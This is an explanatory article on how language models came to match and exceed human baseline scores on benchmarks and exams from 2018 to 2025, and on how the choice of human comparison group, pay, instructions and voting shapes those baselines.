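# How fast language models passed average human performance, and what that says about AI progress

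## What "average human performance" means and how it is measured

In artificial intelligence research, average human performance is the score that people with no special training get on a test that machines also take. Since about 2018, researchers have commonly used it to judge language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and can then answer questions, write and converse. Around 2018, the best models scored lower on reading tests than crowd workers, who are people paid to do small online jobs. By 2026, language models had matched or beaten most people, and many specialists, on a wide range of tests. The meaning of such a comparison depends on who took the test, how many people took it, and how the researchers turned their answers into one number.

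### Benchmarks, baselines and chance

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A *human baseline* is the score that a stated group of people got on a benchmark, or an estimate of what they would get. A person or model guessing blindly will get about 25% right on a multiple-choice test with four options, and about 50% on a yes-or-no test. Because this *chance score* differs from test to test, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, warns against comparing raw accuracies across benchmarks.

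A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so close to the highest possible score, or to each other, that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, plots the scores on each benchmark against a general measure of capability and fits an S-shaped curve. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability moves a model most of the way from the bottom of the curve to the top, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

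Someone who answers every question correctly can still score below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a reading test. The passage says shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The key gives "true", so a careful reader who answers "false" loses the point.

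### Four groups of people

The human baselines in these comparisons have ranged from online workers paid a few dollars an hour to olympiad champions. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* sorts the published ones into four groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Example of a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers or other people with no special training in the task | 88.4% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions |
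| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people working outside their own field | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions |
| Domain expert | People with doctoral-level or professional training in the field | 81.2% on GPQA Diamond from one group, 69.7% from another |
| Top performer | Some of the best people at the task, such as olympiad gold medallists | 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems |

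Some of the human scores behind these labels come from very few people, and scores with the same label can differ. The 90% on MATH comes from one person, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the skilled-generalist score of 40% comes from one doctoral student in computer science. The average-human score comes from nine people on one common-sense test and from three volunteers on a test of visual reasoning. The two expert scores on GPQA Diamond are more than 11 points apart, although both groups had or were working towards doctorates. A model that scored 75% could therefore be called better or worse than domain experts, depending on which group it was compared with.

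### A worked example: MMLU

The benchmark MMLU shows the problem best. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to cover far more material than earlier tests. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination. One of the easier questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, while one of the harder ones describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid cancer surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel explains it.

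To test a model, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and the question, followed by the word "Answer". The model computed a probability for each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the researchers counted the most probable letter as its choice.

There are two human baselines. One comes from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who scored 34.5%. If a worker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). A score of 34.5% gives a *k* of about 13%, so most of the workers' correct answers could have been lucky guesses. The low score is not surprising, since the questions cover 57 subjects that people must study to learn, and few people have studied more than a handful of them.

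The other baseline, 89.8% for experts, is an estimate, and no group of experts sat the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores from real examinations where they could find them, such as around 87% on the medical licensing questions, and made what they call an "educated guess" where they could not. The result represents a hypothetical panel with a strong candidate in every subject, and probably no living person could match it alone. The 95th percentile is also a high bar for the word "expert". General-Purpose AI Policy Lab classifies this baseline under domain experts, although its own definition of top performers includes anyone in the top 5% of test-takers.

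A model that scores 60% is 25.5 points above the crowd workers and 29.8 points below the estimate for experts. It can accurately be called either above or below human level, and a reader who sees only one of those descriptions can't tell which baseline was used. The baselines are so far apart that a model could improve for years and still score between them. There is also little in between to compare it with, because the Policy Lab's list has no MMLU score for skilled generalists, the group that would show how a well-educated person does outside her own subject.

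### How researchers make a baseline

The crowd-worker figure at least comes from people who took the test, but such a figure also depends on many small decisions. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) describes these decisions in detail for GLUE, a benchmark of nine tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman hired workers through an online platform. Each worker read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, and could check the answers. Anyone who got fewer than 65% right could not go on. Practice paid $7.60 an hour on average and the main task $17. The researchers then drew 500 random items from each task (145 from one very small one), collected answers from five workers on every item, and compared the majority answer with the key. The overall score was 87.1.

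The human score depends on who takes the test. On one of the nine tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the crowd workers scored 66.4, where 100 is perfect agreement with the answer key. Five doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

Human scores also depend on the instructions workers receive. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, the workers did clearly worse than the models of the day, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the answer key. The models had learned from 364,000 labelled examples, while the workers had seen 20. When the researchers kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the overall human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7. Part of that rise came from the remaining items being easier, since BERT, a leading language model at the time, also gained 3 points on them. The workers gained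 more than twice as much, which suggests that unclear instructions had held them back on the items that were removed.

Screening workers raises a human baseline. *SuperGLUE* (2019), the harder successor to GLUE, trained workers first, admitted to the main task only those who scored at or above the median in training, and then took a majority vote of five. The resulting baseline reflects the combined judgment of the better half of a crowd, so "average human" describes it only loosely.

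The vote alone can be worth many points. Suppose that each of five workers gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

So the same five people have a baseline of 80% if we average their scores and 94% if we take their majority vote. In practice people tend to miss the same hard items, so the gain from voting is smaller, though not zero. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two figures that could each be called "the human score". Individual crowd workers scored 77%, and a panel scored 98% when a puzzle counted as solved if at least two participants had solved it.

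Researchers have mixed these methods even within one benchmark. Declerck and colleagues found that most of the ten SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, while a task on word meanings used the average of a few annotators' scores. For SQuAD1.1, an older reading test, researchers scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, which they treated as correct. This measures whether people pick the same words, and Declerck and colleagues think it probably understates how well people read.

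A human score is less reliable when it is based on fewer test items. On six SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 items per task, while models answered the full test set. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions and one of the six tasks, those 100 items were 3% of the test. People scored 89%, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. The best of the leading models that Declerck and colleagues list scored 3.4 points higher than people, so a different sample of 100 questions could have erased its lead.

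Human scores may also depend on how much effort workers made. Pay for the SuperGLUE baselines ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 an hour on the six tasks with 100 items, and was unreported for one task. SQuAD1.1 workers had a target of five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low wages reduced some human scores. This is reasonable, but pay varied along with the task, the workers and the scoring, so these figures cannot isolate its effect.

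Newer benchmarks often set longer tasks, which makes it more important to know what tools the human participants could use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) requires the candidate to build a working AI agent for a simulated business user. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Allowing this makes sense if the aim is to compare an AI system with the way people now work, but the "human" score then measures people working with a language model and doesn't show how they would have done without one.

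A single paper can use baselines that differ in all these ways. *VISTA* (2026), which tests an AI system on games and visual puzzles, takes its human baselines from several sources. For one set of games, ten newcomers per game had at most 30 minutes each. The baseline for each level is the median among players who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck. For another set, the players were two graduate students in computer science, and *VISTA* uses the novice's result. A third baseline is the median of 106 people recruited online, and a fourth is the mean of 16 adults with university degrees.

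### Choosing whom to average

Even a large and careful sample leaves open which population it should represent. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies test whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, colleagues or crowd workers. It proposes estimating how the whole world's population would do on each question. No one can test a sample that represents the whole world, so the researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that did take a test, using age, schooling and other facts about them. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. That check is fair within the populations that took the tests, but weak for people far outside them.

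Other definitions are narrower. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the machine. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the "well-educated adult" as its standard. All three definitions are defensible, and each would give a different score for "human level" on a test of school mathematics.

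An average also doesn't show how widely people's scores vary. Burden and colleagues imagine two benchmarks on which people average about 50%. Everyone scores 50% on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A model that scores 60% is 10 points above the human average on both, but it beats everyone on the first and only about 60% of people on the second. Burden and colleagues add that a few extreme scores can distort a mean, which is a reason to prefer the median. To make baselines comparable, they recommend screening participants by education or technical knowledge, giving everyone identical instructions and scoring, and recording each participant's background so that later researchers can adjust the figures.

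### A review of 115 baselines

The most systematic study of these practices is *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025). It draws on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. The paper condenses this advice into a checklist and applies it to 115 published baselines for large, general-purpose models. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and machines reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance often rest on them.

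Romero and colleagues list three faults that reviews of human baselines have found: the sample of people is small or chosen for convenience, people and models answer different test items, and the uncertainty in the human score is not reported. BoolQ had the first two. Its human score came from workers on a single marketplace and covered only 100 items, while models were scored on the full test set.

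Wei and colleagues still regard human baselines as vital for interpreting a model's score. They ask researchers to make them more carefully, and offer the checklist as a guide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, sets similar requirements that a reader can check one by one. A report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any difference between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why.

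### How long machines took to cross the human range

Older research instead estimated how long machines take to go from playing like a beginner to beating everyone. AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, collected estimates for several games and one test of vision. These range from a few years to decades and depend heavily on the definitions of "beginner" and "superhuman".

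In chess, the ends of the human range are fairly clear because players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their wins and losses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the beginner level at 800 and finds a program at about that level in 1957. It dates superhuman play to 2006, about 49 years later, when the program Rybka was rated 2902, higher than any human has ever been. The 2006 date is solid, but the 1957 date comes from a diagram in a book that gives no source for it, as AI Impacts admits. Using Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov as the end point would shorten the crossing to 40 years, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating.

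Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The range starts at beginner level (30 kyu, the lowest rank), which programs had passed by 1987 at the latest. It ends at the level of the top-ranked player, whom AlphaGo beat in 2017. Grace acknowledges that this match alone doesn't settle who was stronger, and so relies on a later version of AlphaGo that won 89 of 100 games against the one that played the match. AI Impacts gives broadly similar estimates for other games, with about 38 years for draughts in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and about 21 years from beginner to high professional level in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

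Programs took about 3 years to go from beginner to superhuman performance at image classification, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program's answer counts as correct if the right label is among its five guesses. The beginner level was 81% correct, the median score of five people, including friends of the researchers, who tried the task without training. A program passed that score in 2012. The superhuman mark was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories, and a program beat it in 2015.

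The range of human performance may be narrower on ImageNet than in chess, so we can't conclude that progress in vision was sixteen times as fast. Nobody devotes a lifetime to sorting ImageNet pictures, so the top of the human range there is one diligent annotator, while in chess it is the world champions. Another history of the ImageNet contest, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, sets beginner level at about twice the human error rate, which programs reached in 2013, and superhuman level at half the human error rate, which they reached in 2017. By that measure, the crossing took four years instead of three. This history also uses 5.1% as the human error rate, but treats it as the average person's.

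## 2018 to 2022: models pass the crowd workers

In January 2018, Microsoft and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba each reported that a program had scored higher than people on a reading test. Over the next three years, models passed the human baselines on several harder tests. By the end of 2022, they had also outscored the average rater on many tasks that researchers had picked because earlier models failed them.

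### SQuAD

Microsoft and Alibaba tested their models on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowd workers wrote its more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). The answer to each question is a run of words in the paragraph, and the reader has to pick it out. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity".

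SQuAD has two scores. *Exact match* is the share of questions on which the reader picks exactly the same words as one of the workers whose answers make up the key. *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. Suppose the key has "monsoon trough" and the reader picks "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so two of the reader's four words are in the key (a precision of ½), and both of the key's words are in the reader's answer (a recall of 1). F1 combines the two:

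2 × (½ × 1) / (½ + 1) ≈ 0.67.

The same answer gets nothing on exact match.

People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most of the misses were like the monsoon example, where two people agreed on the answer but chose phrases of different lengths. Models had an advantage here because they trained on 80% of the articles and could learn how long the workers' answers tended to be.

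The human score also changed with the version of the test and the method. The same procedure gave people an F1 of 90.5% on the questions set aside for developing models. For version 1.1 of the test, which later models used, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists human scores of 82.3% on exact match and 91.2% on F1. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, used a different method and got a human F1 of 80.7%, while the best published model at the time scored 77.8%. By that measure, models were within three points of people five months after SQuAD appeared.

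By the official figures, models took longer to pass humans. Rajpurkar and colleagues' own simple statistical model had an F1 of 51.0%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 was 67.8% in August 2016 and passed the human score of 91.2% in September 2018, about 27 months after the test appeared.

Models had passed people on exact match eight months earlier, and that result made the news. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) gave Alibaba's score as 82.44% and Microsoft's as 82.65%, against 82.304% for people. Both leads are smaller than the 95% margin from sampling error alone, which is about 0.75 points either way for each score on a test set of roughly 10,000 questions. The article also quoted an Alibaba scientist who said machines could now answer questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy, which is true only if the machine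 is first given a paragraph containing the answer.

SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the paragraph, so a reader also has to know when not to answer. The best F1 rose from 66.3% in May 2018 to 89.47% in March 2019, just above the human score of 89.45%. Synced (2019), a news site covering AI, reported that a system from the Chinese company iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology had beaten people on both scores. The system was built on BERT, a language model Google released in late 2018.

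### GLUE and SuperGLUE

SQuAD tests one skill, so a program could pass it and be useless at everything else. GLUE, which appeared in April 2018, averages scores on nine tasks. In one item, the model has to judge whether a sentence stating that women are poorly represented in parliament follows from one stating that very few women sit in parliament in most Pacific countries. The correct answer is that it does.

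The best average score on GLUE was 70.0 at launch, 80.5 with BERT, and 83.9 by late May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman published the crowd workers' score of 87.1. People still led on six of the nine tasks, but nearly all of their overall advantage came from WNLI, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Its designers removed the statistical clues that models usually exploit. People scored 95.9 on it, while the best system scored 65.1, no better than always giving the most common answer. On the other eight tasks, people averaged 85.9 and the best system 86.2. So when researchers first measured how well crowd workers did on GLUE, the best system already matched their average on all the tasks except WNLI.

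Models passed the human average on the overall GLUE score within weeks. By early July 2019, XLNet, a model from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, had scored 88.4. It scored above 90 on WNLI, where earlier systems had been stuck.

All of these systems had learned from thousands of labelled examples of each task, which is called *fine-tuning*. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 5,000 examples per task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, and with a limit of 500 it fell to 68.5. The workers had scored higher than all of these with only 20 examples. The 2019 crossing shows that a model with a large training set could match people who had just read the instructions, but people were still far better at learning a new task quickly.

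SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, appeared in May 2019, and BERT trailed people on it by nearly 20 points. In one task, the test-taker sees a word in two contexts, such as "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", and decides whether it has the same meaning in both. Google's T5 model reached 88.9 in October 2019, 0.9 points below the human baseline of 89.8. Closing the remaining gap took another 15 months, until Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 in January 2021.

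| Test | Appeared | Human score | Model that passed it | When | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | June 2016 | 82.3 | Alibaba's and Microsoft's systems | January 2018 | 19 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 91.2 | Top leaderboard entry | September 2018 | 27 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | May 2018 | 89.5 | iFLYTEK and Harbin's system | March 2019 | 10 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | XLNet | By July 2019 | 15 |
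| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | DeBERTa | January 2021 | 20 |

Models kept improving after they passed people. In the public rankings that Declerck and colleagues reviewed for their 2023 paper, the human baseline was 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. People were still well ahead on some other benchmarks. On XTREME, which covers dozens of languages, they led the best system by 8 points. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, people scored 87% and the best system scored 54.2%.

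The systems at the top of these rankings were specialists, and the first version of ChatGPT did much worse. Declerck and colleagues collected its scores on five SuperGLUE tasks, which it attempted without fine-tuning or solved examples. It trailed the human baseline on all five, by 2.2 points on yes-or-no questions and by 42 points on COPA, a task about causes and effects. Models had passed people on SuperGLUE by 2021, but that did not mean the chatbot released the next year would do so as well.

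### The Dynabench chart

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known chart of models passing human scores. It plots the best score on several benchmarks over time, setting the first recorded score on each at −1 and the human score at 0 so that tests with different scales fit on one graph. Scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls, took well over a decade to reach the human score, while scores on SQuAD and GLUE took little more than two years at most.

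The chart gives some support to the view that AI progress is speeding up, and people often cite it as evidence for this. But the slope of each line also depends on how far the first model was below people. That gap was 17 points on GLUE and about 40 points of F1 on SQuAD 1.1, if we start from Rajpurkar and colleagues' model. A test that starts with a smaller gap will tend to have a steeper line, even if models improve at the same rate. The times in the table also do not shrink steadily, since SuperGLUE lasted longer than GLUE.

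Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to argue for a different kind of test. On their platform, people write questions while a current model tries to answer them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. When the models improve, people write new questions. Declerck and colleagues report that models scored far below people on a version with questions about pictures. They also warn that this method can fill a test with rare cases, and that a question written to fool one model may be of little use for judging others. The low scores partly reflect how people chose the questions, so they are not a fair estimate of the gap between models and people on ordinary questions.

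### MMLU and BIG-bench

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could attempt a new task after seeing a few solved examples in its input, with no fine-tuning. This made it practical to test one model on hundreds of different tasks.

On MMLU, the 57-subject test, the best models were ahead of the crowd workers from the start. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the test in September 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the workers 34.5%. If we correct for guessing as before, the scores are about 25% for GPT-3 and 13% for the workers. GPT-3 did much better in some subjects than in others, scoring 69% on American foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, which is close to chance. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored near chance overall.

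By the spring of 2022, Chinchilla, a model from the AI company DeepMind, had reached 67.5%. That was about 60% of the way from the crowd workers' score to the 89.8% estimate for experts, up from about a sixth of the way for GPT-3.

BIG-bench, a much larger project, appeared in June 2022. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) presents its 204 tasks, which cover subjects including logic, linguistics, chess and social bias. The 450 contributors wrote many of them to be too hard for the models of the time. Hired raters also did the tasks, which gave two human scores. The *average-rater* score is the mean of the raters' scores on a task, and the *best-rater* score is the highest.

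When researchers combine many tasks, the best-rater score no longer represents any one person, because it takes the top scorer on each task, and the best rater at chess may be poor at linguistics. Luck also raises the score, because the highest of several scores is more likely to come from someone who guessed well. The average-rater score has neither problem, but it measures hired raters, who may differ a lot from the general public.

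PaLM, a Google model announced in April 2022, was the first to pass the average rater overall. In *PaLM*, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) compared the model with people on 58 of the tasks, with five solved examples for each. Its combined score was above the average rater's but well below the best rater's. The average rater still did better on about a third of the 58 tasks.

### BIG-Bench Hard

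In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) collected 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. Many of the tasks need several steps, such as working out who ends up with which object after people swap them a few times.

Earlier tests had required models to answer straight away. Suzgun and colleagues used *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the solved examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. A model given such examples tends to write out its own reasoning before it answers. In the swapping task, it can write down who holds what after each swap and use that text in the next step, whereas a model that answers at once has to work out all the swaps in a single pass.

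When answering directly, PaLM beat the average rater on 6 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code as well as text, on 5. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 tasks and Codex on 17. Codex's average score rose from 56.6% to 73.9%, above the average rater's 67.7% but far below the best rater's 94.4%.

These gains came from giving the same models different instructions, so some of their failures on BIG-bench had come from the way researchers asked the questions, just as unclear instructions had lowered the crowd workers' score on GLUE. A model's low score in this period shows how it did with one kind of prompt, and a better prompt could sometimes raise that score above the human average.

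### A forecasting contest

Most people who followed the field did not expect progress to be this fast. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, the set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They gave a central estimate and a range of possible scores with a probability for each.

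Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their predictions with the results on 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image recognition under attack (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that forecasters had given a 90% probability. Forecasters missed by more on MATH, where the best score was 6.9% when the contest opened and they didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was surprisingly fast. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

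The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text. The researchers used majority voting: Minerva produced many solutions to each problem, and they counted the most common final answer. With a single solution per problem, it scored 33.6%. The doctoral student in computer science who took the test scored 40% without voting, so Minerva beat the student only with it. Majority voting had also raised the crowd workers' scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE.

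There are reasons to discount the forecasters' miss. The prize money came to about $20 per person for each question, so they had little reason to work hard. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter. Finally, Google published Minerva's result on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the best score on MATH would have been far below 50%, and the forecasters could have looked too optimistic.

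Steinhardt still thinks progress was surprising. He had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026, and they could enter any range they liked. Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so they had seen only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score four years later. This is better evidence than the Hypermind result because it does not depend on the pay, the website or the exact day.

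The miss led Steinhardt to begin publishing his own predictions. In a larger forecasting tournament later in 2022, one participant cited his results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the "superforecasters" in that tournament, people with strong records on other subjects, at first gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts after learning of Minerva. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 did well, with the MATH result slightly below and the MMLU result somewhat above his median forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters also did well on MATH that year but again set their MMLU forecast far too low.

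### Were these models "superhuman"?

Declerck and colleagues argue that the evidence did not justify calling models superhuman. They studied SQuAD and SuperGLUE most closely, and their objections concern the answer keys, the models, the human baselines and the choice of test items.

SuperGLUE's answer key is also wrong for a passage that says an art collector died at the age of 81. It marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" as wrong. In other cases the right answer is unclear. At a conference in Copenhagen, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people whether "line" means the same thing in the two contexts quoted earlier. Eleven said yes, which is the official answer, and 14 said no.

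Models could also use *shortcuts*, patterns in the data that lead to the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. On several tests of whether one sentence follows from another, programs did surprisingly well when they saw only the second sentence. Crowd workers had written many of the false sentences by adding a word such as "not", so that word was a good clue to the answer. BERT's accuracy fell to chance or below on test items that other researchers built to make such clues fail.

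Low pay may also have held down some human scores. Workers earned $3.60 an hour on the SuperGLUE task of finding a missing name in a news story. They scored 91.7, and the best model scored 96.4. Declerck and colleagues think the pay could partly explain the gap.

People and models often answered different items too. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, people answered 500 items and scored 93.6, while the best model answered 3,000 and scored 96.0. The sampling margin on the human score is about 2 points either way, so the model's 2.4-point lead is only slightly larger than the chance selection of items could produce. This objection doesn't apply to the missing-name task, where people answered the whole test set and the model's lead was larger.

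The objections weaken the GLUE crossing the most. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7. If XLNet gained 3 points on those items, as BERT did, it would score about 91.4, still below people. This is only a rough estimate because no one published XLNet's score on those items, but it suggests that the 2019 crossing depended on confusing questions. DeBERTa's half-point lead on SuperGLUE is also too small to trust, given how many problems the test has.

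Models later built larger leads on SQuAD, including 8.3 points on exact match for version 1.1. Shortcuts and phrase length could explain much of this, and there is direct evidence that the models read less well than people. When researchers wrote new questions in the SQuAD format, the models' average F1 fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people's scores hardly fell.

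The results on the broad tests are harder to dismiss this way. GPT-3 and PaLM were given only a few solved examples from each task, so they had little chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote the questions. GPT-3's lead of 9.4 points over the crowd workers on MMLU is also too large for a few wrong answers in the key to explain. But the crowd workers were a weak baseline, because they mostly guessed.

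Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that, without a fair comparison, no one could claim that people were still better than models either. The scores from 2018 to 2021 show only that fine-tuned models could match an answer key about as well as briefly trained, modestly paid workers could.

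## 2023 to 2025: models pass exam candidates and specialists

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and compared its test scores with those of people who had prepared for the tests, such as would-be lawyers and university applicants. Over the next two years, models also passed the scores of people with doctorates and of an olympiad gold medallist.

### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-4's scores on more than 30 exams and contests, using recent past papers and practice exams. OpenAI put solved examples before each multiple-choice question, and people experienced in grading such exams marked the formal essays. OpenAI then converted the results to each exam's scale and estimated GPT-4's *percentile*, the share of human candidates who scored lower.

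| Exam | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biology olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 87 / 150 | 99th–100th | 31st–33rd |
| GRE verbal (graduate school entry) | 169 / 170 | 99th | 63rd |
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 298 / 400 | 90th | 10th |
| SAT maths (university entry) | 700 / 800 | 89th | 70th |
| LSAT (law school entry) | 163 | 88th | 40th |
| GRE writing | 4 / 6 | 54th | 54th |
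| AP English Literature (advanced school course) | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest), 2022 | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 392 | Below 5th | Below 5th |

GPT-4 beat most candidates on most of the exams but did badly on literary essays and in contests. It solved no problems in about half of the simulated Codeforces programming contests, even with ten attempts at each problem. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, 3.4 points below the estimate for experts.

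### The dispute over the bar exam

The bar exam result drew the most attention. Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from essays and practical writing tasks. Three months before that result, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had found GPT-3.5 about 17% behind human candidates on the multiple-choice part.

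Law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito helped test GPT-4 on the bar exam. They reported a score of 297, one point below OpenAI's figure, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Even Arizona, which has a high pass mark, requires only 273.

The dispute is about GPT-4's rank, the 90th percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found no source for it in OpenAI's report. A draft paper by Katz and his colleagues mentioned a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration". The exam's organisers publish no such chart, but Illinois used to publish one for its own, similar exam. In the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

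February candidates are a weak comparison group, because most of them are retaking the exam after failing in July. Of the 710 people who took it in Illinois in February 2021, 426 were retaking it. Martínez therefore worked out where GPT-4's score would fall in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
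| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows he had no chart, so he assumed that scores follow a bell curve. Official data put the average first-time score at 287.6. To estimate the spread, he used the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / *z*,

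where *z* is the position on a standard bell curve that has the observed share of failures below it. On the resulting curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4. About 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark, and so fail. That leaves 69 out of every 100 who pass, and GPT-4 beats 62 − 31 = 31 of them, or about 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure in its tables for a score of 300.)

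GPT-4's score of 298 can therefore place it in the top tenth or slightly below the middle, depending on the comparison group. A percentile means little unless we know that group, and the right group depends on the purpose. To compare GPT-4 with newly qualified lawyers, we should exclude the candidates who failed.

The prompt affected GPT-4's rank about as much as the choice of comparison group did. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions and simply asked it to answer them, it got 70.9% right. With solved examples and more detailed instructions, it got 79.5%, which would raise its rank on that part from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among candidates who passed.

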